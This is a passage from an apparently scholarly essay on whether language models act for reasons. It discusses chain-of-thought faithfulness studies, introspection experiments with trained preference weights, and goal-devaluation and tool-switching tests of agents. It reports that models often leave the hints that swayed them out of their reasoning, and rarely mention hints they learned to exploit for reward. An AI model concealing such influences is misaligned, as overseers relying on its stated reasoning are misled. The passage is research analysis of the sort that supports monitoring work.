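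We can't treat the difference between 39 and 69.7 per cent as a year's progress, because the same model, or nearly the same one, can have very different rates in different experiments. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found a rate of 74.8 per cent, whereas Chen and colleagues had found 39 per cent. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company providing access to the model may have updated it, and the new test had a broader standard for acknowledging a hint.

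Comparing older and newer models within Young's experiment is fairer, since they all received the same hints. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, disclosed more than the older DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3.5-27B had a disclosure rate of 68.3 per cent, compared with 56.3 per cent for QwQ-32B, an earlier model from the same family. This is some evidence that disclosure has risen, but only in two families. Young tested no version of Claude, so these results don't show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successors do better than 25 per cent.

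The rate also depends on who decides whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint and didn't just mention it. For comparison, Young also had a program search for revealing phrases, and three other models judged the cases where it found none. The two methods gave different results for the same answers:

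| Hint | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Disclosure rate, phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

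When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning probably mentioned the professor nearly every time, but Sonnet 4 often judged that the reasoning didn't rely on that opinion. Suppose the opinion led a model to choose C. If the model mentions that the professor favours C but claims to have reached C independently, it discloses the hint but misdescribes the hint's effect. To explain its choice faithfully, the model would have to say that the professor's opinion made a difference.

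Young's prediction that explanations would omit subtle hints more often than obvious ones was only partly right. As judged by Sonnet 4, explanations most often omitted hints that applied social pressure and most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking the rules. Perhaps a stolen answer gives a model something to write about, such as whether to use it, whereas agreeing with a professor looks like ordinary good sense. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, experiments that use only wrong answers as hints may overstate how often explanations acknowledge hints in everyday use, where most suggestions are probably meant to help.

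These rates are for the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but most people read only the answer. Young also ran a rougher search for words such as "professor" or "grader", and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning and about 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that the models "systematically suppress" the hint in their answers. But an answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning, so we would need to know whether it leaves out hints more often than other things that mattered as much.

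Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model for correct results raised its disclosure of hints a little at first, but then the improvement stopped. When training led a model to exploit hints to earn rewards, it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. We might expect this if the reward depends on the answer and nothing in the training favours mentioning its source.

### Weights trained into a model

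Experimenters can also train the cause of a choice into a model. *Tell Me About Yourself*, a forerunner of Plunkett and colleagues' study, reports that models trained on examples of risky economic choices could describe their own policy as risk-seeking, although none of the examples described that policy.

Plunkett and colleagues asked whether models could be more precise. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, such as size and ceiling height. They gave each feature a random weight between −100 and +100. A flat's score was the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, and Macbeth always preferred the flat with the higher score.

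For a simpler case with two features, suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, so he likes light and dislikes high ceilings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat has 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, and the second has 0.5 and 0.1. The first flat scores 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40 and the second scores 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.1 = 36, so Macbeth chooses the first flat despite its high ceiling.

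The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The examples never stated the weights. After training, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had largely worked.

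In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to state how heavily they were weighing each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, which they couldn't see, or from common sense, because the weights were random and as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, without the extra training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

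A correlation of 0.54 is an achievement here, but it means that the reports account for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared is about 0.29). Someone relying on these reports would often know roughly what mattered to Macbeth, but would sometimes be badly wrong about a particular feature.

The models' reports improved after Plunkett and colleagues gave them examples of correct reports for half of the characters. When tested on the other half, the models reached correlations of 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best human result. The examples also improved reports about new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But common sense may have helped with the new characters, because the models had only their ordinary training to draw on in judging, for instance,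 which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer.

The researchers later found similar results when they left out characters such as Macbeth and had the models choose for themselves. This addresses the objection that the models were reporting Macbeth's preferences, not their own. With or without the characters, the training had given the models a consistent way of choosing, and their reports partly matched it.

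### Choosing correctly before reporting correctly

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed the same process during training. They used Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, so that they could examine the models' internals. They again trained the models only on choices, never on reports.

The largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, learned to choose largely as the training required before it learned to report its weights accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Much later, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports became accurate even though the model had no examples of reports to learn from.

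This did not happen in all the models. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never reported their weights accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth. In another family, Gemma 4, only the larger of two models gave accurate reports, and its choices and reports improved closer together in time. So we can't assume that a model able to act on a set of weights can also report them.

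Atkinson and colleagues investigated what had changed inside the large Qwen3 model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. They removed the effects of the new training from successive layers to see how this affected the choices and reports. The results suggested that the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the time the reports became accurate. Perhaps the model could already put information into words, but only if it appeared early enough.

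They tested this idea on a 40-layer model with 14 billion parameters, which had failed to report its preference weights accurately when they trained all its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, so that the preferences had to be stored there, its reports became much more accurate. This is good evidence that where a model stores its preferences affects whether it can report them, at least for this task.

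### Whether the report comes from what drives the choice

A report can be accurate without being caused by what it describes. In that case, changing the thing described would not change the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says it is a transformer, the usual design for language models, because it was trained to say so. The model needn't have examined its own design to give this answer.

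The same could be true of Macbeth's weights. Training on his choices might have given the model a way of choosing and, as a side effect, a separate stored description of it. Plunkett and colleagues accept that they didn't rule this out. The stored description would still include the factors that determined the choice, so the explanation would be faithful on the definition used here. But if the model's way of choosing later changed, the description might stay the same and become false.

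Atkinson and colleagues looked for a connection between choosing and reporting. They trained 64 small additions to the large model, in 32 pairs. Both members of a pair learned the same new character's preferences, but one was built on the early version of the model and the other on the later version. All 64 chose well, but only those built on the later version reported accurately. For each addition, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to choosing and to reporting.

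In the accurate reporters, the same parts tended to matter for both choosing and reporting. The researchers measured how similar the patterns of contributions were for the two tasks, with 1 meaning the same and around 0 meaning unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the most important layer was the 38th for both tasks. In the others, it was the 38th for reporting and the 49th for choosing.

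The accurate reports seem to draw partly on what drives the choices, which makes a wholly separate description less likely, though 0.34 is far from complete overlap. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so some of the difference might reflect longer training rather than accuracy. A stronger test would be to change the weights inside an accurate reporter and see whether its choices and reports changed together, unlike the hands of the clocks.

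Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They set two conditions. The report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. The model must also represent its own states *as* its states, not just use them. A thermostat, for example, uses its temperature reading but doesn't represent that it has one.

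Singh and colleagues praise Plunkett and colleagues for controlling against guessing from the input, but use their own experiments to criticise other work. In one kind of study, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple program could predict the labels just as well from the words in the input, so the model's success was not good evidence that it had access to its internal activity. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

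Singh and colleagues also examined a study in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that Claude could sometimes tell when he had added a pattern representing a concept to its internal activity. They suspected that such a model might detect only that something was odd. They tested four open-weight models and included trials in which they pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without directly altering its internal activity. The models often reported interference in these trials too, even though the researchers had told them to distinguish the two cases.

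A faithful explanation may not have to meet their second condition, which is demanding. Davidson thought that nobody could be surprised without having a belief about a belief, whereas his critics thought it was enough to register that things had changed. Similarly, a model might reliably report that it gives light a weight of 80 because whatever produces that weight also produces the report, without representing this as a fact about itself. Its explanation would then name what determined the choice, but would not show that the model knows its own reasons in the way a person might.

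### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

Plunkett and colleagues point out that hint experiments usually test what models mention without being asked, while their own experiment tests what models can report when asked. The two can easily differ. A guest may not mention that he finds your curtains ugly when he explains why he would rather sit in the garden, even if he would tell you so if you asked.

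Asking for weights also makes the model's task easier. The question lists light, ceiling height and the other features, so the model only has to put a number on each and can't leave one out. A model explaining its answer to an exam question has to decide what to mention. It would be fairer to ask that model to rate the influence of both the professor's opinion and the facts in the question. We could also let a model trained on Macbeth's weights choose a flat and explain the choice in its own words. If light had a weight of 90 and the explanation discussed only the size of the flat, we would know that a model can omit something it is able to report.

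The causes also differ. Macbeth's weights came from many similar choices and affected every later one, whereas a hint appears once and may affect only one answer. Because the hint is in the prompt, a model can mention the professor without knowing anything about its own workings. But it might need such knowledge to say that the professor's opinion changed its answer, which is what Young's stricter judge checked for.

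Caring about ceiling height is also more respectable than copying an answer, so a model that has learned to write explanations people approve of might mention the first and leave out the second. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the models in Young's study, as judged by Sonnet 4, acknowledged stolen answers more often than they acknowledged a professor's opinion.

A disclosure rate of 25 per cent and a correlation of 0.54 measure different things. The rate is the share of explanations that mention one cause, whether or not the rest of the explanation is true. The correlation measures how well five numbers match another five across many characters, which is little evidence of whether a model would volunteer any of them. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, just as people can report quite accurately what they weigh and still explain why they chose a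 face they had turned down.

### What an omitted hint leaves open

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, would rather judge a model's explanations by whether they are good public justifications than by whether they describe what caused the choice. If a self-driving bus brakes hard and gives a sound justification, that justification may meet Brophy's standard even if it is a "sound confabulation". The justification would help us decide whether braking was acceptable. But if the bus braked because of a sticker on a lamp post, it may brake at the next sticker when there is no good reason to, and we couldn't predict that from the justification.

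What caused the choice still matters, but an explanation can leave out one cause and be right about others. Someone who says she took a flat for its light and short commute may not mention the agent's charm, even though she would have hesitated without it. Her explanation is incomplete, but the light and the commute may still have persuaded her. Nobody's explanation names everything that affected a choice, so faithfulness has to be a matter of degree.

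Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments overlook this. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. By the usual test, at least 80 per cent of the explanations for changed answers did not mention the hint. They then checked whether the reasoning in those explanations had nevertheless affected the answers.

To test whether the written reasoning affected the answer, researchers replaced it with three dots, left the hint in place, and checked whether the model still gave the hinted answer. In many tests, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one it changed in 60 per cent. So the reasoning sometimes mattered even though it didn't mention the hint. But in most tests with the small models, the answer usually stayed the same, which suggests that the hint alone was often enough to produce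 it.

They also separated the hint's effects more exactly, using *causal mediation analysis*. A hint can affect an answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of picking C when it is given the question without a hint, followed by the reasoning it wrote without the hint. The experimenter adds the hint but keeps that reasoning, and the chance rises to 30 per cent, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. The experimenter then removes the hint and substitutes the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the chance of C is now 35 per cent, the hint has an indirect effect of 25 points through the reasoning.

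With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. This effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. Larger models gave less uniform results. In Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning written after a hint in the question's data made the hinted answer less likely.

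Part of their case is weaker. They also had the models explain their answers many times, to see whether explanations that left out the hint were just incomplete. For one model, about 90 per cent of questions with the professor hint produced at least one explanation that mentioned it within 16 attempts. But if each attempt had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would include at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time, and someone who read a single explanation would usually not learn about the hint.

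Zaman and Srivastava reply that extra attempts should then have helped with every kind of hint, but in the small models they made little difference with two of the three. However, 16 attempts would also make little difference if each had almost no chance of producing a mention. The repeated attempts show that these models can produce an explanation that mentions the professor, but not that the explanations without a mention describe the same reasoning in fewer words.

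The model that judged the explanations was also unreliable, which is another reason to be cautious about any exact disclosure rate. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it by hand, it had caught only 31 per cent of the explanations that mentioned the hint, and only 36 per cent of those it picked out did mention it. They repeated the test with three dots using only explanations that contained no hint words, and their conclusions did not change.

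The mediation results are harder to dismiss, and they make it less clear what the models' reasons were. Imagine a student, Nora, whose professor says that the answer to a problem is C. She looks for an argument for C and writes down one that seems convincing, without mentioning the professor. The professor's remark led her to consider C, and she might have found an argument for B if the professor had said B, but her argument may still be what convinced her. The remark could then explain why she answered C without her counting it in favour of C, as oversleeping explained why Sandis's man missed the lecture. Or she may have trusted the professor and written the argument because students are supposed to give one. Her explanation would read the same in both cases. We would learn more by showing her a mistake in the argument and seeing whether she still answered C.

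## Testing a language model's choices without relying on its words

We can find out what a language model's choices depend on without relying on what it says about them. Similarly, showing Nora a mistake in her argument would tell us something about her reasons even if she never mentioned them again. Experimenters studied why the rats pressed the lever by changing what pressing produced, or how much the rats wanted it, and counting the presses.

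### Relevant and irrelevant changes

A model can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, so experimenters can estimate how likely it is to make a particular choice. They can then change one consideration and see how far that probability shifts. The shift means little on its own, because models' choices also shift when nothing relevant has changed. A useful measure compares the two:

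sensitivity = shift after a relevant change − shift after an irrelevant change

A shift after a relevant change counts only if it goes in the direction that the change favours. Suppose two models each choose 100 times between a flat in Elm Street, 15 minutes from the tenant's office, and a similar one in Mill Road, 50 minutes away. Elm Street comes first in the list. The experimenter swaps the commuting times, then restores them and swaps the order of the list instead. These invented figures show how often each model chooses Elm Street:

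| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 80 | 80 |
| Commuting times swapped | 30 | 72 |
| Order of the list swapped | 70 | 25 |

Model A's sensitivity to the commute is 50 − 10 = 40 points. Model B's is 8 − 55 = −47 points, because the order of the list affected its choice far more than the commute did. The original choices alone could not have distinguished the models, and both might have explained their choices by citing the shorter commute.

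The experimenter should also change what the tenant wants. If the tenant works from home, swapping the commuting times should make little difference to Model A's choice. If the model still switched away from Elm Street as often as before, it would be responding to short commutes whether or not they served any purpose. Hurley's first condition requires the choice to depend on ends and means together.

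A model's answers vary somewhat even when the question is identical. If each version of a question is asked 100 times, a drop from 80 to 70 in the number of times the model chooses an option could easily be chance, so the experimenter should also repeat the original question unchanged. The variation can be much larger in long tasks. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) reports that tool-using models, which can run searches, edit files or operate other software, gave inconsistent results on 38 to 74 per cent of repeated tasks.

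It isn't always obvious which details of a choice are irrelevant. A user might list her favourite flat first, and a model trained to please users could take the order as a hint. The experimenter can reduce this problem by shuffling the list and telling the model that the order is random.

### Whether models have stable preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no such scale. Larger models' choices fitted a scale better and were less often circular in this way.

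The researchers asked about each pair of outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like a preference. But the habit then looks like indifference, because a model that always chooses the first option will choose each outcome half the time. The combined answers can therefore form an orderly scale even if some individual choices depended only on which option came first.

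Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models seemed to express different cultural preferences when the experimenters presented the questions differently. This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because averages can be orderly even when single answers are not. But averages are less useful for explaining why a model made one particular choice.

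In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals. A model that wants to win at chess in one conversation and to write a good poem in another would be no more inconsistent than two people with different goals. Alternatively, a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers.

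Neither suggestion does much to support the idea that Model B chose for reasons. If its 100 answers came from 100 agents, no single agent would have contradicted itself, but the order of the list would still largely explain which flat each one chose. And if Model B were trying to please the tenant, it should have given her commute more weight. Still, the possibility of separate agents is a good reason to change the conditions within a single conversation or task, as experimenters did with individual rats.

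### Making a goal worthless

An experimenter could repeat the outcome devaluation test with a tool-using model by giving it one tool that finds train times and another that finds hotel prices, and rewarding it for both kinds of result. In a separate phase, without the tools, the model would learn that train times no longer earned a reward. The experimenter would then return the tools but give no feedback on the results, so the model would have to combine what it had learned in the two phases.

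In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of the test in which experimenters train one copy of a model briefly and an identical copy for a long time. If the second copy keeps working for an outcome after it has become worthless and the first does not, long training has produced something like a rat's habit. They have not run the experiment, and nobody seems to have published a completed version with a language model. Ida Momennejad and colleagues came fairly close in 2023 with a set of tests called CogEval. In some of these tests, they described rooms and rewards to a model in words and then told it that a reward had changed.

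Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took recorded runs from simulations of a household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They stopped each run partway through and replaced the task with one for which the next recorded action was wrong. For example, if the recorded action was to select blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. They left the rest of the prompt unchanged and counted how often models still took the recorded action.

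They did this at intervals while training seven open-weight models on successful runs. In most settings, the more training a model had, the more often it took the old action. In one case, a model correctly wrote that its task was to put two mobile phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Anyone relying on its words would have thought it was pursuing the new task.

This test was easier than the rats' in that the prompt stated the new task in full, so the models did not have to combine separate experiences. But the prompt also contained a record of steps towards the old task, which may have made the test harder. The models still clearly failed to change the means when the end changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. A model can predict the next recorded action by checking the task or by continuing the familiar sequence of steps,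 and training rewards both methods equally.

The researchers then penalised a model during training if the recorded response fitted a similar but wrong task too well compared with before training. One model, Qwen3-8B, now repeated the old action less often, and its average success on unfamiliar types of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. The change made little difference to success when the researchers chose the wrong tasks at random. Perhaps those tasks were so different that a model could reject the recorded response without reading the task carefully.

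Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with a meaningless string of letters and told the models that they could ask the user a question. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, still took an action in 81.3 per cent of its responses in the household, 36.7 per cent in the laboratory and 94.6 per cent in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7 per cent of the time when the earlier steps suggested what to do next, but 28.9 per cent of the time when it had a choice left to make.

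Acting without a stated task can be reasonable, because the earlier steps are evidence of what the task was. If you found yourself at a till holding grey curtains, you might infer that you had come to buy them, but you might also ask. Before 920 of its 960 actions in the shop, another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote that the requirements were missing. Liu and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it classified all 920 actions as depending on the missing details.

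A goal can also lose its appeal because something better becomes available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players fill a net with crabs, octopuses or fish. The offers of each animal change, and players lose their progress if they switch to another. People tend to persist with their chosen animal long after they should have switched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled fewer nets than people did and was worse at choosing the best alternative when it switched. People's mistakes in this game show that a creature can act for reasons and still give up a goal too late.

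### Tools that silently stop working

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested whether models respond when an action stops achieving its goal. Four models worked on scheduling tasks for 90 turns. They had three groups of tools that could do the same job under different names, but only one group worked at a time. Tools from the other two groups returned only a failure notice. Ye randomised the order of the tools between runs and gave them neutral descriptions, so the models had to find out by trial which ones worked.

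After 15 turns, the working group changed without warning. After 40 turns, Ye made copies of each run. In some copies, the group that had worked at the start began working again. In others, a group that had never worked began working, and in the rest nothing changed. Since the copies shared a history up to that point, any consistent difference between them was due to the change after turn 40. The table gives the percentage of turns after the 40th in which each model completed the task.

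| Model | No change | Earlier group works again | New group works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

All four models did worst when they needed the group of tools that had never worked before. Some runs settled into a routine that left out the working tools and kept to it despite repeated failures. DeepSeek's runs tended to commit to one group early, so they did very well if it was the right group and very badly otherwise. This looks like the rats' approach to the food recess, although the tools these models kept using had sometimes worked earlier in the run.

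GPT-5.5 seems to have coped much better, but a model could complete every task by using all the tools every time, without learning which ones worked. GPT-5.5 did something like this when the new group was the one that worked. It tried all three groups in 51 per cent of turns, and only about a quarter of its tool calls went to the right group. When nothing had changed, it tried all three in only 16 per cent of turns. So it responded to the change by trying more groups of tools rather than by switching to the one that worked.

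In another version, Ye told the models to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to change groups after a failure. Ye scored accuracy by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working tools after each switch point, so a model that used those tools for half its calls in each of two periods would score 0.25. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo's only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32.

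The instruction did not tell the models which tools worked, so GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek must have been able to learn this from the failures. Without the instruction, they made less use of what they could learn. GPT-5.5 may have been sensibly cautious, since the test had no penalty for extra calls and a tool that had failed might have started working again. An experimenter could check this by penalizing each call. If GPT-5.5 then used only the working tools, its earlier use of a wider range of tools would look like a response to the circumstances.

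An agent can also notice that a goal has lost its value but miss a change in how to reach it. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses learners that store where each action eventually leads, without working through the steps in between. Such a learner will stop as soon as the result becomes worthless. But if an intermediate step now leads somewhere else, it will keep choosing the old route until it has learned the new result. A full test of a tool-using model would therefore also change an intermediate step, such as the folder where one tool saves the files that another tool needs.

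### Carrying a reason into a new setting

Sheba chose well between numerals and badly between piles of candy. To look for a similar "island" in a model, an experimenter could teach it through trial and error that the cheapest supplier delivers urgent orders late. The experimenter could then give it a different kind of task with the same structure but new names, tools and wording, such as choosing a translator for an urgent letter. A model that had learned only to avoid one supplier would not be able to apply the lesson to the new task.

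Existing studies mostly make smaller changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to reach a goal in a grid. The experimenters rearranged the grid without making the task harder, so a model guided by the goal should have done equally well. They also found that the model sometimes moved towards a key even when the key was useless, perhaps because it had carried over an association from the stories and games in its training data, where keys usually matter.

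Ye also used sets of tools for dealing with computer faults and storing files, but tested each set separately. Those results therefore don't show whether a model that has learned to abandon failing tools in one setting will do so sooner in another. Liu and colleagues' improved training provides some evidence of transfer, because it reduced the repetition of old actions even with replacement tasks that weren't in the training, but the models were still working in the same three simulated worlds. Even a complete failure to transfer would show only that a model's reasons were as limited as those of Hurley's imaginary monkey, which could rank its companions but not its trees.

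### Discrediting a source

The chimpanzees that switched boxes after seeing the stone also had evidence of food in the other box, which made the switch hard to interpret. An experimenter can easily avoid this problem with a model. Suppose a model has to order a part from one of two warehouses, North or South, which at first seem equally likely to have it. A stock list shows the part at North, so the model chooses North. It then discovers that the list is a sample file with invented entries.

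The list is now worthless, so the model should have no preference between the warehouses. If it usually switches to South, it is treating the discovery as evidence that North doesn't have the part. If it stays with North as often as before, it is ignoring the discovery. In other runs, the model would learn only that the list had moved to a different server. This irrelevant change would serve as a comparison, much as the leaf did for the chimpanzees.

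Testing a model this way also avoids Niederl and Virányi's Acquisition Problem, because we can tell a model in writing that a list is unreliable, even if it has never followed the list to an empty warehouse.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question with two possible answers. The model then received advice from another model, along with a statement of how accurate the adviser was, and answered again. The experimenters could show or hide the model's first answer before it gave its second, which they could not do with people, who remember what they said.

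The models were less likely to change their first answer when they could see it. Seeing it gave them no new evidence about the question, so it should have made little difference. They also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with their answer, compared with advice that agreed. The first bias can make a model change its answer too rarely and the second too often, and both depart from the Bayesian pattern that the chimpanzees roughly followed. But the experiment varied how reliable the adviser was from the start. It did not discredit advice after a model had accepted it, as the warehouse test would.

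### Inability, and gaps between words and choices

A model may fail one of these tests because the task is too hard for it or because it doesn't fully use its abilities. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They used smaller tasks to estimate each model's abilities, then checked how fully it used them when given a larger goal. For example, a model that can measure blocks accurately and stack them, but builds a poor tower because it takes too few measurements, is not fully using its abilities.

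Most of the models tested fell short of what their abilities allowed, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. If goal-directedness is measured by how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal, a weak model that does everything it can is more goal-directed than a strong one that does less than it could. But this standard doesn't measure whether a model adopts the right means when its goal changes. A model could use all its abilities to pursue a goal and continue after the goal had become pointless.

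*Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that tool-using models can repeat a bad move even when their internal activity represents a better one as more valuable. Changing that activity along certain directions linked to value changed which moves the models preferred. A model that makes a move it represents as worse resembles Sheba, who, on Boysen's account, knew the rule but could not follow it when she saw the candy. The comparison is loose because there is no evidence that the model is tempted by the worse move.

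A model's stated values may also be a poor guide to its actions. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with the actions they selected in particular situations. The two often didn't match, and the size of the gap varied across models and situations. Not every mismatch is a fault, since a person can value honesty and still choose to tell a white lie. But we can't assume that a model's choices will follow its stated priorities.

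In other settings, words and actions agree quite well. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes models that managed simulated investments and had to switch between goals such as increasing profits and reducing emissions. When the experimenters asked the models at the end what their goal was, the answers generally matched their behaviour. When a model that had switched goals stated a goal that departed from its instructions, that goal was nearly always a mixture of the two. This agreement is better evidence that the models' statements are accurate than fluency would be, but the experimenters could establish it only by checking what the models had bought.

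Models may also fall short of the standards they apply when judging answers. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, had models compare their own answers, and those of a stronger model, with answers that people had preferred. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the stronger model's answers an average score of 0.643 and its own 0.524. Qian and He call such gaps irrational, but they may instead reflect limited ability, since most people can recognise a better essay than they can write.

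### Changes announced in words

A rat learns that its food has gone bad by eating it and falling ill. But an experimenter usually tells a model in words that something has changed, and the words may suggest the right response. A model that reads "the client no longer needs the train times" may stop looking for them because it has combined this fact with its goal, or because stopping usually follows such a sentence. An announcement therefore makes success less informative, though the test still has value, since people also act on what others tell them.

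Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which three groups of people learned to fear a picture of a face. One group received a shock after seeing it, another watched someone else receive a shock, and the third was only told to expect one. All three showed the same signs of fear when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, the first two groups still reacted but the third did not. So being told something can produce the same behaviour under ordinary conditions as learning it from experience, without having all the same effects.

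Ye avoided announcements by letting the models discover which tools had failed. The failure notices were still text, but they contained no statement that the reliable group had changed and no advice on how to respond. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test that goes further, in which a model would explore a maze and, after each move, the experimenters would directly alter its internal activity in a direction associated with doing well or badly. They would later reverse these rewards and see whether the model reversed its choices. Nobody has yet reported running this test. Words might still matter indirectly, because researchers often find such directions by recording a model's activity while it reads text about the relevant state.

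### Descriptions of rational behaviour in the training text

Unlike the rats in Adams and Dickinson's experiments, language models have trained on psychology textbooks, advice columns and novels, in which people give up worthless goals and stop trusting liars. A model might therefore behave correctly in a familiar test because it has learned what a sensible person would do there.

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), an early study, reports how GPT-3 did on a standard task in which a player looks for treasure in two places. The player chooses between two actions, each of which usually leads to a different place but occasionally leads to the other one. If an action unexpectedly leads to the other place and the player finds treasure there, a player acting from habit will repeat the action. A player who understands the task will switch, because the other action usually leads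 to the place with the treasure. GPT-3 tended to switch, which suggests that it was planning. But psychologists had used this task for years and published descriptions of how people solve it, so GPT-3 may have learned the pattern from its training text.

Schulz and Scheuber propose checking whether other models can predict a result from the text alone. They tried this on a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious answers after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other companies predicted how a person's answers would change, and their predictions matched the direction and size of the changes in GPT-4's answers. So the study could not show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was just continuing familiar text. For changes produced by training, Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving a description of the training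 to a copy of the model without that training. If the copy behaves the same way as the trained model, the description alone may be enough to produce the behaviour.

This check is less useful for testing whether a model acts for reasons. If Model A chooses Elm Street because of its short commute, other models will predict the choice, but so would anyone who knew what the tenant wanted, and we predict sensible people in the same way. As Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge, a correct prediction doesn't show that the process being tested for is absent. A model that had learned from text to give up worthless goals might do so reliably in new situations, and we would then want to know how widely.

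The most informative tests would use goals and means that the training text does not connect. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights are a good starting point, because nothing in ordinary text suggests that Macbeth prefers low ceilings. An experimenter could train such a preference into a model, give it several unfamiliar tools for finding flats, and let it discover which one finds flats with low ceilings. The experimenter could then switch the tools without telling the model, or remove the preference through further training, and see which tool the model chose next.

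## What fluent speech without known reasons does to the dispute

Suppose the model failed the test with low ceilings. It would keep using a tool that had stopped working, and keep looking for low ceilings after training had removed the preference, while explaining each choice in good English. Unlike the rats that pressed levers, which acted on reasons without giving them, such a model would give reasons without acting on them, at least in this task.

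| Case | Does it give reasons? | Do its choices depend on what favours them? |
|---|---|---|
| Malcolm's dog | No | Perhaps, but a single chase can't show it |
| Rats at the lever | No | Yes, until pressing becomes a habit |
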